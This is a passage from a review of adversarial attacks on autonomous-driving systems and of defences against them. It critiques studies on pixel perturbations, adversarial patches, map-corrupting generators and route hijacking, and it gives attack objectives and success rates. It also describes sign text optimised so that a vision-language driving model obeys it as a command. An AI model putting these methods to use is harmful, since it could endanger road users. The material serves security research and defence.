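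Suppose the safe path scores 5.0 and a dangerous one 4.7. Lowering the first score by 0.16 and raising the second by 0.16 switches the choice, however far apart the two paths are. More generally, let $m$ be the difference between the scores, and let $\Delta Z$ be the change that the perturbation causes in the network's internal features. If a change of size $\|\Delta Z\|$ can move any score by at most $L_\phi\|\Delta Z\|$, a switch requires

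$$2L_\phi\,\|\Delta Z\|>m .$$

This condition is necessary for a switch but not sufficient, contrary to the paper's theorem, because $L_\phi$ limits how far the scores can move and doesn't guarantee that they move that far. Whether small perturbations are enough therefore has to be determined from the experiments.

Picking the highest score has no useful derivative, so DERAIL trains on a weighted average of the candidate paths,

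$$\hat\tau=\sum_v \mathrm{softmax}(\beta\ell)_v\;\tau^{(v)},$$

where $\tau^{(v)}$ is candidate $v$, $\ell_v$ is its score, and $\beta$ now controls how strongly the average favours the top candidates. The gradient can run through this average to the pixels. During testing, the planner picks a single path as usual.

The attack loss rewards three kinds of bad path: driving far ahead without swerving, moving far to the side, and slowing down abruptly. It doesn't use the positions of other cars, but a path that goes straight ahead regardless of traffic will often cause a collision.

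These aims partly conflict, since the first rewards forward movement and the third penalises it. In a smaller test, removing the braking term raised the collision rate for three of the four planners, for example from 49 to 57 percent for GTRS-Dense. Removing the term for driving ahead lowered the rate for all four.

### Strong in the pixels, weaker on a patch

The digital version of DERAIL alters only the front camera's images, using a separate perturbation for each frame that changes pixel values by at most 8 of 255 levels. The patch version pastes a learned pattern onto the nearest suitable vehicle, 5 to 10 metres ahead. The patch is half as high and half as wide as the vehicle's bounding box. The table gives collision rates in percent on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The clean rates differ because the patch tests use only scenes with a suitable vehicle.

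| Planner | Clean | Best other digital attack | DERAIL, digital | Clean, patch scenes | Random patch | DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0 | 21.0 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13.6 |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3 | 29.8 | 50.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5 | 30.8 | 45.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9 | 8.0 | 25.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

(The paper's conclusion gives a highest collision rate of 60.4 percent, but in the results that figure is the rate at which GTRS-DP left the road.)

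The digital comparison is good evidence that an attack's objective matters. All the attacks had the same pixel limit, yet one that maximised the change in DiffusionDrive's image features hardly affected its collision rate. To find out why DERAIL did better, the team compared attack gradients with the gradient of a separate loss that directly rewards collisions. On two drives, the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.35 and 0.50 for DERAIL, but was close to zero for DP-Attacker, which maximises the planner's training loss.

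The patch raised collision rates by 1 to 12 percentage points, compared with 18 to 39 for the digital attack. *Off the Rails* attributes the difference to the patch having to work across many frames without changing. An experiment in its appendix suggests that this is only part of the reason. The experiment added one fixed perturbation to the whole front image in every frame. For three of the planners, this still raised collisions 72 to 78 percent as much as using a separate perturbation for each frame. Only GTRS-Dense largely resisted the fixed perturbation. The patch's small area therefore probably matters more than its being fixed, at least for the other three planners.

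The patch tests were also relatively easy because the team trained a separate patch for each drive, tested it on scenes from that drive, and pasted it into the images instead of photographing a print.

The paper reports 100 percent attack success for the digital version on every planner, but any drop in the driving score counted as a success. By that definition, patches of random texture succeeded in 42 to 55 percent of cases, so the collision rates are more informative.

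Even those rates come from an open-loop test, although the appendix describes it as closed-loop. For each recorded frame, NAVSIM simulates a car following the planned path and checks whether it hits anything, but the simulated movement never produces a new camera image. A real car would replace the plan long before reaching its end. An attacker who still controlled the camera feed could spoil the next plan too, but the experiment doesn't test whether successive bad plans would together cause a crash.

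The attack also transfers poorly between planners. Perturbations had almost no effect when moved between DiffusionDrive and GTRS, which process images at different resolutions, and a small effect when moved between versions of GTRS.

### Changing the map that the planner receives

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, attack MapTR, a network used at an earlier step to turn images from the cameras around the car into a map of lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. A planner that relies on this map may send the car across a boundary that has disappeared from it, or stop the car for a boundary that doesn't exist.

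Their attack, MIRAGE, doesn't add a perturbation to the pixels. It searches the inputs of an image generator that learned from real driving scenes. In outline, it solves

$$\min_z\;\ell\big(f(g(z,c))\big),$$

where $g$ is the generator, $c$ is the true road layout, $z$ is the code that determines the rest of the image, and $\ell$ falls as the map becomes more wrong. The search starts from a code that reproduces the recorded scene. Holding $c$ fixed keeps the road itself the same, and a further term steers the search towards changes such as shadows or a wet surface.

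The attack removed 57.7 percent of the road boundaries that MapTR would have detected, compared with 72 percent for an ordinary pixel attack. It also added an average of 1.88 false boundaries per scene, which neither the pixel attack nor an earlier patch attack did. Routes planned from the altered maps by a conventional path-search algorithm stopped without cause in 33 percent of cases and left the road in up to 52 percent.

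The team then gave the images to VAD, a network that plans directly from camera images. MIRAGE had used only MapTR's gradients, so the attack on VAD was black-box. Wang and colleagues conclude that access to the mapping network alone is enough to cause harmful changes in the planned path. But they list VAD among the driving systems that incorporate MapTR, so success here would be weak evidence that the attack works on a planner with an unrelated mapping method. The abstract reports that removing boundaries corrupted 96 percent of planned trajectories, but it doesn't name the planner, and a corrupted trajectory doesn't necessarily end in a collision.

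These are open-loop results on altered versions of recorded scenes. The team also imitated some of the patterns with chalk on a closed road and recorded them with a camera rig. The chalk changed MapTR's detections in the intended direction, which makes it more plausible that the attack works outside generated scenes, but this test did not measure the effect on driving.

### Patches against three vision-language models

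*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) compares three models that recommend driving actions in words. Dolphins and OmniDrive connect their image and language parts in different ways. LeapVAD first lists the critical objects in the scene, then selects an action.

Because the models' answers have different formats, the team needed a loss that would work for all three. They chose a target sentence for the model to produce, such as one saying that the driver should accelerate because the road is clear. A separate network converts the target and the model's answer into lists of numbers, $e_{\text{target}}$ and $e_{\text{answer}}$, that are similar for sentences with similar meanings. The loss is

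$$1-\frac{e_{\text{answer}}\cdot e_{\text{target}}}{\|e_{\text{answer}}\|\,\|e_{\text{target}}\|},$$

which is zero when the two point in the same direction. The attack is black-box and estimates its gradients by querying the model with randomly altered patches.

The team tested two scenes in CARLA. In one, a car approaches a pedestrian on a crossing, with the patch on a bus shelter. In the other, a car drives along a motorway beside a concrete barrier, with the patch on a billboard, and the patch is meant to make the model recommend turning right into the barrier. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each model recommended the dangerous action, and the percentage in which its description mentioned the hazard without and with the patch.

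| Model | Accelerate | Mentions pedestrian | Turn right | Mentions barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1 | 92.3 → 21.2 | 79.2 | 88.5 → 47.9 |
| OmniDrive | 71.8 | 89.7 → 34.8 | 75.6 | 91.2 → 58.3 |
| LeapVAD | 68.4 | 94.6 → 48.2 | 81.7 | 87.4 → 52.1 |

Without the patch, the models recommended an inappropriate action in 4 to 6 percent of frames. The combined success rates, from 73.5 to 76.0 percent, are too close to rank the three designs. LeapVAD's list of critical objects seems to have helped it keep mentioning the pedestrian, but the model still recommended accelerating about two-thirds of the time.

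The size of the effect is surprising. When the car has to brake, the bus-shelter patch is only 5 to 7 percent as wide as the camera image. Dolphins shrinks that image to 336 pixels across, so the patch's 512 columns of pixels become about 20. The search also used only 3,000 random directions to optimize a pattern with 786,432 values. Fernandez and colleagues compare the attack only with normal scenes, though a patch of random noise would have been a valuable control. They describe the search as querying Dolphins, but don't make clear whether they trained separate patches for the other two models. If they didn't, the results for those models measure transfer from Dolphins.

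Some of the motorway figures are inconsistent. The paper reports that the attacks worked only at distances between 5 and 30 metres, and that the team sampled a frame every half second. At 85 km/h, a car covers those 25 metres in about one second, which allows two or three frames. Yet the paper also reports that the billboard misled LeapVAD for an average of 7.8 frames in a row. The speed, the sampling rate or the effective distance must have differed from the figure given.

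Fernandez and colleagues count a success for each frame in which the model recommends the wrong action, and report neither crashes nor changes in the car's path. Although they describe the experiments as closed-loop, the results are no stronger evidence about driving than those of an open-loop test.

### Misreading a scene and obeying a sign

A model may recommend a dangerous action because it has misread the scene. Dolphins sometimes wrote that the road ahead was clear when a pedestrian was crossing it. But misreading doesn't explain every failure in the table. OmniDrive recommended turning right in 75.6 percent of the motorway frames and mentioned the barrier in 58.3 percent. If both figures cover the same frames, it did both in at least a third of them. (The team searched the descriptions for keywords, so a sentence such as "there is no barrier" would also count as a mention.)

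A model can also read a scene correctly but wrongly treat words in it as a command. For example, it might read a roadside sign that says "turn left" and turn left, even though the sign has no authority to direct it. The *CHAI* attack exploits this error by optimising the text on a sign so that the model follows it as an instruction. Its success rate on DriveLM, a vision-language driving model, was 81.8 percent. That rate counts the model's decisions, so it is best treated as open-loop evidence.

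The two failures need different remedies. A sharper camera or a better image encoder should make misreading less likely, but could make a malicious sign easier to read and therefore more effective. The model can't ignore all text, because a car has to obey stop signs and temporary diversions. It needs to judge which signs are real traffic instructions, which human drivers do partly from a sign's shape, position and context.

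It isn't always obvious which failure an attack has caused, because optimised lettering might also work as a visual pattern. Changing only the words, while keeping the sign's size and colours, could show which it is. If the model then follows the new words, it is responding to their meaning.

### Leading a car to another destination

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes JackZebra, an attack meant to lead a car to a destination of the attacker's choice while it keeps driving normally. Another vehicle drives in front of the victim with a screen on its rear. Like Patel's billboard, the screen can change its image as the victim responds, but it also stays in view as the victim moves.

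Before the attack, the team trains one patch for each of five steering directions. The training solves

$$\min_p\;\max_{\delta_b,\,\delta_s}\;L\big(y^*,\,f(\text{frame with }p\text{ and }\delta_b,\;s+\delta_s)\big),$$

where $y^*$ is the output that the attacker wants and $s$ contains the victim's other inputs, such as navigation commands. While one optimiser improves the patch $p$, another alters the background by $\delta_b$ and the other inputs by $\delta_s$, within limits, to make the patch fail. Earlier patch attacks mostly trained for good average performance over many views. This one trains for the worst conditions the second optimiser can find.

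During the attack, the lead vehicle estimates the victim's sideways distance $l$ from the attacker's route and its heading error $\Delta\theta$. It then computes a steering correction

$$\Delta\phi=-k_l\,l-k_\theta\,\Delta\theta$$

with fixed positive constants $k_l$ and $k_\theta$, and displays the patch whose direction is closest. Yoon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose what the victim should detect. Here a simple hand-written rule does a similar job, because the attacker has a map, a route and a direct view of the victim.

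In one example, the victim car's navigation required a left turn, but the attacker wanted the car to go straight. As the car began to drift left, the screen switched to a patch for steering right, and the car continued straight through the intersection.

Sun and colleagues tested the attack in closed loop in CARLA on two driving networks: SimLingo, a vision-language model that also outputs a path, and TCP, a smaller convolutional network. The attacker may know the victim's weights but has no access to its outputs during the attack. The team chose three false routes from each of 13 starting points: one with one intersection, one with two and one with three. A hijack succeeded if the victim reached the attacker's destination before a time limit.

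| Intersections | SimLingo | TCP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Total | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

Longer routes were somewhat harder. The attack succeeded on 10 of the 13 longest routes, about as many as expected if SimLingo had a 12 in 13 chance of following the attacker through each intersection. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the failures to external causes, including red lights, narrow roads and crashes of the simulation software.

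After the patch changed, the victim's steering moved in the intended direction only 73 percent of the time for SimLingo and 79 percent for TCP. The attack could still reach its destination because the lead vehicle measured the error and tried again. In most of the earlier experiments, feedback from the closed loop helped the victim recover from mistakes, but here the attacker also uses feedback to correct its own.

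A driving network may tend to follow the car in front whatever that car's screen displays, so the 34 successes don't by themselves measure the effect of the patches. The steering responses are better evidence, because if the patches did nothing, the steering should move in the intended direction about half the time.

The researchers also report that the attack worked against a small remote-controlled car on two indoor tracks, with a phone as the screen. A TCP model on a separate server steered the car from its camera images, so this test was also closed-loop, but the conditions were very different from those of a full-sized vehicle in traffic.

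## Measuring whether an attack changes how the vehicle drives

In the JackZebra experiments, an attack counted as a success only if the car reached the attacker's destination. Few papers use such a strict criterion. In a 2022 survey, Shen and colleagues found that only 16 of 63 attacks and defences (25.4 percent) had any system-level test, and the rest had only component-level tests. For camera-based object detection, the most popular target, the share with a system-level test was 7.4 percent. For attacks in two neighbouring fields, drone security and speech recognition, the shares were 100 and 94 percent. One reason for the difference is that a research vehicle costs about $250,000, by Shen and colleagues' estimate, and even a simulator needs a good deal of engineering before it can run an attack.

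In their 2025 taxonomy, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define a system-level failure as a departure from the vehicle's functional or safety requirements. If the detector misses a stop sign but the car still stops at the line, no system-level failure has occurred.

### Why a missed detection may change nothing

Take a car that approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, or 13.4 m/s. At speed $v$ and deceleration $a$, it needs a distance of

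$$d_{\text{brake}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop, which is 15 metres at 6 m/s². If the camera can detect the sign from 40 metres away, the car has 25 metres, or almost two seconds, in which to detect it and still stop in time. An attack that hides the sign only at close range comes too late, because the car is already braking. An attack that works only beyond 40 metres hides nothing that the detector would have found.

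Tracking makes the attacker's task harder. Suppose an attack hides the sign in 70 percent of frames, independently from one frame to the next. A tracker that deletes an object after six consecutive missed frames will lose the sign fairly easily, since the chance of missing it in any given six frames in a row is $0.7^6$, or about 12 percent. One that deletes it only after 60, as in Jia's study, will practically never lose it. Even an attack that works on 98 percent of frames has only a 30 percent chance of hiding the sign for a given 60 frames in a row. This is consistent with an estimate from Jia's team, cited by Shen and colleagues, that 98 percent success against the detector may not be enough to affect tracking.

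Other sensors can also contradict the camera, as the lidar did in Jha's experiments, and a vehicle that has drifted slightly off course may steer back. All of these protect against errors that are brief or badly timed for the attacker, but they help much less if the error is still present when the vehicle has to act.

Shen and colleagues ran three published stop-sign attacks in a simulator, at five speeds and in nine combinations of weather and light. One attack hid the sign from the detector in more than 90 percent of frames within 10 metres. At 10 mph, the other two hid it in every frame of their best 50-frame stretch. Yet those two never made the car cross the stop line, and the first did so only at 10 mph. The tracker had registered the sign from further away and still had it on record when the detector lost it. Low speed helped the first attack because the detector missed the sign in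 more consecutive frames. At 20 frames a second, the car covers the last 10 metres in about 45 frames at 10 mph but only 15 at 30 mph.

### Missed signs without a violation

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, based their simulation on measurements from a real road. They printed attacked stop signs at full size, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often four detectors found the sign in each distance range. They then simulated a car with a tracker, the lane-following planner from Baidu's Apollo, and standard controllers. The simulator supplied the sign's true position as a detection, which the team randomly dropped at the miss rate measured for the car's current distance. The loop was closed because the car's movement determined which miss rate applied next, but no detector processed simulated camera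 images.

The team tested five pairings of attack and detector. The attacks succeeded on about 45 percent of frames on average, and the best succeeded on 71.2 percent. None made the car drive past the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

The component-level scores average over all distances, including those at which a detector misses even a clean sign, so they partly measure misses that the attack didn't cause. The first column of figures below shows the average for the clean sign, calculated in the same way from the published results.

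| Detector | Clean sign missed | Attacked sign missed | Violations under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 66.4% | 71.2% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | 44.5% | 53.1% and 53.3% (two attacks) | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | 26.0% | 41.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |

For YOLO v2, the attack added less than five percentage points to the success rate that distance alone produced. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one. Because an ordinary sign scores 66 percent, it is much less puzzling that an attack with a 71 percent success rate caused no violations.

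The attacks also failed at the distances that mattered most. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake, and between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, YOLO v3 still detected one of the attacked signs in 90.4 percent of frames, so the tracker was tracking the sign before the car needed to brake.

The simulation may understate the danger somewhat, because it drops detections independently of one another. Real misses tend to come in streaks, for example when glare lasts for several frames, and a long streak makes a tracker delete an object. The simulation was also run only ten times per setting, and zero violations in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 31 percent.

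### Adding the vehicle to the attack

Wang and colleagues traced the failure to the views that earlier attacks use to train their patterns. Those attacks sample the sign's size in the image uniformly. But as a car approaches at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign spans $s$ pixels is proportional to $1/s^2$, because a distant sign grows slowly in the image. With sizes from 30 to 416 pixels, signs smaller than 100 pixels make up 18 percent of training under uniform sampling but 75 percent of the frames on a real approach.

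SysAdv samples sign sizes as a driving car would encounter them. It also trains only within a critical range, from the farthest distance at which the detector can find a clean sign down to the braking distance. Any closer, the car can't stop before the line whatever it detects. The next table gives the attack success within the critical range and the resulting violations.

| Detector | Success in range, original | Success in range, SysAdv | Violations, original | Violations, SysAdv |
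|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 33.1% | 84.6% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 33.8% | 65.6% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 |
| YOLO v5 | 26.6% | 57.4% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30, 100% at 35 |

The violation rate rose from zero to an average of about 72 percent. Neither change was enough by itself: realistic sizes alone produced 20 percent and the restricted range alone 28 percent. (The comparison leaves out speeds at which the car also ran the clean sign.)

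A slower car was harder to attack here, whereas in Shen's tests low speed helped the attacker. At 25 mph the car needs only about 10 metres to brake, so the pattern has to keep working until the sign is large in the image. Low speed gives an attack more frames to outlast the tracker, but it also lets the car start braking closer to the sign.

The finding that the original attacks caused no violations depends on how hard the car brakes. In further tests with YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the original attack still caused no violations when the car braked at 6 m/s². At a gentler 3.4 m/s², violations occurred in 20 percent of runs with one tracker setting and 50 percent with another. Some of these may not be due to the attack, because the car needs 36 metres to stop at the gentler rate, and between 35 and 40 metres YOLO v5 detects even a clean sign in only a quarter of frames. The paper reports no clean-sign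 runs for these settings.

The finding also does not extend to every kind of object. An earlier T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians led to collisions in 47 percent of simulated runs, and SysAdv raised this to 82 percent, again with no collision rate for runs without an attack. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign result as a reason for closed-loop tests on hardware, but it also cites road-surface patches that, before SysAdv, had made a lane-centring system leave its lane within a driver's reaction time.

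### Two pedestrians, half a pattern each

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, measured both levels in the same CARLA runs. They altered a picture of a red camellia so that a detector would report a stop sign, using YOLOv5 as the surrogate. The victim model was SimLingo, which JackZebra also attacked. Either one pedestrian wore the whole picture on a T-shirt, or two wore half each, with the halves lined up from the camera's viewpoint. The pedestrians stood still or walked along the pavement at about the car's speed. The team removed the junction's real sign and counted an attack as successful if the car came to a full stop because the model had reported a stop sign.

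The table gives the results for two pedestrians, with ten runs per row. The last two columns are average numbers of reports per run.

| Clothing and movement | Full stops | Stop signs reported | Pedestrians reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained pattern, walking | 5 | 22.3 | 1.6 |
| Unaltered flower, walking | 3 | 23.0 | 0.9 |
| Plain clothes, walking | 1 | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| Trained pattern, standing | 0 | 25.8 | 8.3 |
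| Unaltered flower, standing | 0 | 26.3 | 7.5 |
| Plain clothes, standing | 0 | 21.8 | 17.1 |

A single pedestrian never stopped the car in 60 runs, with or without the pattern.

The model produced more stop-sign detections when the pair stood still, but the car stopped only when they walked, so choosing an attack by component-level counts would have meant choosing the wrong one. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that the walking pair kept the pattern in view for longer, so the car slowed well before the junction and was more likely to stop fully.

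There is strong evidence that the pedestrians' movement mattered. Counting the runs in which only one of the pair wore half a picture, the car stopped in 19 of 70 runs with two walking pedestrians and in none of 70 with two standing. The evidence that training the pattern helped is weak. The pattern succeeded 32.57 percent of the time on the surrogate, compared with 0.66 percent for the unaltered flower, but on the victim it produced five stops to the flower's three. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 65 percent of the time. The difference between five stops with the pattern and one with plain clothes isn't statistically significant in samples this small either ($p=0.14$).

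All the runs used one junction and one driving model, SimLingo. Even with no pedestrians in the scene, SimLingo reported an average of six stop signs per run, so it may have been unusually likely to stop at this junction.

### When the simulator only supplies pictures

An experiment can run in CARLA without testing how the vehicle drives. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvAD, which trains one patch against two detectors at once. On a public collection of photographs, the patch reduced the average mAP of three detectors to 28.3. Grey, white and random-noise patches left it between 50.5 and 56.3, so most of the damage came from the pattern rather than from covering part of the object. On the one detector not used in training, mAP was 32.1 with the AdvAD patch and 52.1 with the most damaging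 control patch.

In the CARLA evaluation, Zhu and colleagues put the patch on trucks, took images from several viewpoints and ran a detector on them. The detector's output didn't move a vehicle or affect the next image, so this is a component-level test on synthetic images. For this test, the paper reports selected examples instead of success rates.

A stricter score for the detector is still a component-level test, not a system-level one. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) proposes counting an attack on an image as successful if the detector misses even one pedestrian. If the detector independently has a 20 percent chance of missing each of five people in an image, the success rate under this rule is 67 percent. The rule makes sense for safety, since missing one person can be enough to cause a fatal crash. However, it gives a person on the far pavement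 the same weight as one directly in front of the car.

### A driving score that can favour the crash

Tests that do let the vehicle drive often summarise the result in a driving score. Route completion, $R$, is the percentage of the planned route that the car covers. The infraction penalty, $P$, starts at 1, and every infraction multiplies it by a factor below 1:

$$P=\prod_k p_k^{\,n_k},\qquad \text{driving score}=R\times P,$$

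where $p_k$ is the factor for infractions of type $k$ and $n_k$ is how many the car committed. More serious infractions have smaller factors. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues give the factor for running a stop sign on the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving benchmark, as 0.8. They suspect that this mild penalty is why only SimLingo, among the agents they tried, reacted to stop signs as it should.

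Suppose that under one attack, a car hits another vehicle (a factor of 0.60), runs a red light (0.70), and completes 80 percent of its route. Its driving score is

$$80\times0.60\times0.70=33.6 .$$

Under a second attack, the car stops after 20 percent of the route without an infraction, so its score is 20. If a lower score means a more successful attack, the second attack ranks higher, even though the first caused a crash. The score makes sense for comparing driving systems, which are supposed to finish their routes, but it doesn't distinguish attacks that cause danger from those that only cause delay. *Off the Rails* counts any drop in the driving score as a success, so its measure has the same weakness.

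A study of attacks needs to report collisions, departures from the road, traffic violations and needless stops separately, and to record what the car hit in each collision and at what speed. It should give collision rates per kilometre as well as per run, because a car that stops early has less opportunity to crash. An attack that stops the car early in most runs could lower the number of collisions per run while raising the number per kilometre.

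### What a sound test would compare

Every attacked run needs an unattacked run with the same route, traffic, weather and starting position. The attack's effect is the difference in driving between the two. Without the unattacked run, a sign the car would have missed anyway counts as a success for the attacker.

Testing a random pattern and a plain one, both the same size as the trained pattern, shows how much of that difference comes from training. An ordinary picture is also worth testing if the trained pattern started from one, as the camellia experiment illustrates. For malware that creates false detections, the equivalent control is to put the false box in random places.

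Attacks being compared should have the same pixel limit or patch area, the same number of queries or simulator runs, and similar tuning effort. Otherwise, the comparison may only show which attack had more resources.

Researchers should also repeat the training from several random starting points, as in the five training runs behind Yoon's ablation, because one trained attacker may be unusually good or bad. Running many test drives with the same attacker doesn't solve this problem. The final tests should use routes not used in training and at least one victim model whose gradients the attacker never used. Results on familiar routes with a known victim still help estimate what a well-informed attacker could do, but researchers should report them in a separate column.

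Uncertainty intervals would make the limits of small experiments obvious. Five successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from 19 to 81 percent. A study needs about 93 independent runs per condition to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 50 percent success rate from a 30 percent one at the usual significance level. That is feasible in a simulator but expensive with real cars.

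### Traffic signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed that its altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested how widely such attacks work. The team used four recent car models from popular brands and three published methods for hiding signs. They trained each method on two public detectors and tested the resulting attacks on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, depending on which signs a car could recognise. For each of the 30 resulting combinations, they drove past the sign three times at 5 mph and checked whether the dashboard displayed it when it should.

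In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, it worked on every drive. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers' tests of transfer between academic models.

Those earlier transfer rates also poorly predicted which attacks would work on the cars. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8 percent, never succeeded, while the method with the lowest, 18.9 percent, produced one of the two successes. The car that missed the attacked stop signs still recognised every attacked speed-limit sign.

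Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is how long the cars store a sign. In three of the four models, one second of visibility was enough for the system to register a sign, and it kept the sign on record until the car had passed the location, even if the team had hidden the sign for a minute. A hiding attack therefore has to work throughout the approach, whereas an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once. If the approach has $m$ segments and an attack succeeds in each with independent probability $x$, the chances of success are

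$$x^m\ \text{for hiding a sign},\qquad 1-(1-x)^m\ \text{for creating one}.$$

With $x=0.8$ and $m=5$, these are 33 percent and more than 99.9 percent. When the team applied a version of this calculation to attacks on six academic detectors, the average transfer rate for hiding fell from 39.1 to 12.6 percent. The real drop may be smaller, because the segments aren't independent. Lighting that helps an attack at 30 metres probably helps it at 20 metres too.

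However, sign storage can't explain which cars resisted. The one model that didn't store signs resisted all six attacks on it, and the one model that the attacks fooled did store them. Differences between the academic and commercial detectors may matter more, but the tests can't separate the two explanations because the cars don't show what they detect in each frame.

Each combination was driven only three times, so an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 71 percent. The low speed probably also made the attacks less likely to succeed. At 5 mph, the last 50 metres take 22 seconds, compared with about three at 35 mph, so the cameras had far more chances to detect the sign than they would on a road. The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. To get that figure, the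 team assumed that one model represents its whole brand and included the sales of a fifth brand that it didn't test.

The tests recorded what the car's dashboard displayed, not whether the car braked or changed speed. Most of the attacks failed completely, but two worked more reliably on that car than the original papers had reported for academic models. Success against academic detectors is therefore weak evidence about any particular commercial car, and it can either overstate or understate how well an attack will work there.

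## Defences and how well they hold

A defence can stop an alteration only if it acts at the right point between the scene and the network. For example, if the camera signs its images, the vehicle can tell when malware has changed them, but signing doesn't stop an attack that uses a painted object, because the camera signs an accurate image of it. The table matches five kinds of defence to the three places where an attacker can alter an image.

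| Defence | Software changes the frame | Interference at the camera | Pattern on an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the network on attacks | If training included similar perturbations | If training included similar distortions | If training included similar patterns |
| Detect altered frames | If the detector can recognise the change | Same | Same |
| Prove a bound by masking | Only if the change stays in one small area | Rarely, since most interference spreads | Yes, up to a set size |
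| Cross-check with time or other sensors | If the error contradicts the other evidence | Same | Same |
| Authenticate the image stream | If the check comes after the malware | Only if it acts after signing | No |

### Signing the camera's images

In *Signing Right Away* (2025), a camera sensor and its processor first prove their identities to each other. The sensor then encrypts its images and attaches a message authentication code, a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. If someone changes a pixel value in transit, the tag no longer matches. The processor also rejects repeated or out-of-order frames, so an attacker can't replay an old view of an empty road.

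This protects the connection between the camera and the processor. But the malware that Yoon and colleagues study could run on the processor itself and change a frame after the check. *Certified Control* (2021) moves the check to a separate component. The sensor signs each image and its timestamp, the controller uses the image to find the lane lines, and an isolated monitor verifies the signature. A compromised controller can alter the image but can't sign the altered version. It could still delay an image by up to 0.8 seconds, the maximum age the monitor accepts, and a car at 20 m/s travels 16 metres in that time. The demonstration used stored dashcam images, not a live camera.

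A signature on the raw image also doesn't cover later processing. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026), which concerns Apple's consumer cameras, treats authenticating the raw pixels and showing that the viewable picture comes from them as separate problems. The sensor's signature solves the first, and the second needs a further check. A vehicle that resizes or colour-corrects a signed frame before passing it to the network needs a similar check or has to trust the processing software.

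A 64-bit authentication code adds almost nothing to a camera frame of several million bits, but it can double the size of a small message. In a case study in *Integrating Security in Resource-Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), a standard in-car network couldn't deliver every sensor measurement on time once each one needed a second message for its code.

### Training the network on attacks

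Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop and teaches the network to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner problem, and the defender solves the outer one by adjusting the network's weights $\theta$. The trained network runs as fast as before, but it may resist only the attacks it trained on.

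*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a detector on one kind of patch may not protect it against others. Training on patches that hide stop signs cut the success rate of a strong stop-sign patch from 72.8 to 19.0 percent. Patches on cars still succeeded 50 to 61 percent of the time against the trained detector. Square patches on pedestrians succeeded 64.6 percent of the time, slightly more than the 58.7 percent against an undefended detector.

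Learned attackers could help with adversarial training, because a trained attack generator can add perturbations to every training batch with little computation. But a network trained against only one generator may learn to resist little beyond the kinds of perturbation that generator produces.

Training defences on a variety of patches does seem to help. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, created 94 types of patch with 13 attack methods, some of which use generators. They retrained three defences that find patches in an image on these patches, then tested the defences on two types left out of training. The scores are average precision for detecting pedestrians, where higher is better.

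| Defence | First unseen patch, before | After | Second unseen patch, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.2 | 71.3 | 34.3 | 64.5 |
| Ad-YOLO | 18.3 | 22.4 | 8.2 | 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 52.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 70.9 |

All six scores rose, though one barely did. These are component-level results on photographs. The closest closed-loop evidence comes from Seyam's team, whose retraining reduced collisions but used scenes that altered another vehicle's motion, not the images. Wu and colleagues ran driving tests, but without the adversarially trained detector. It is therefore still unknown whether training on learned image attacks makes a vehicle drive more safely.

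A manufacturer also has to update vehicles already in use. *Elytra* (Neddo, Atindama and colleagues, 2025) trains a small set of additional weights for an existing vision network instead of retraining all of it, and reports that this improved classification accuracy under attack by up to 24.09 percent. The manufacturer can train new weights when someone discovers a new attack, but vehicles stay exposed until those weights are installed.

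### Attacks and a detector in CARLA

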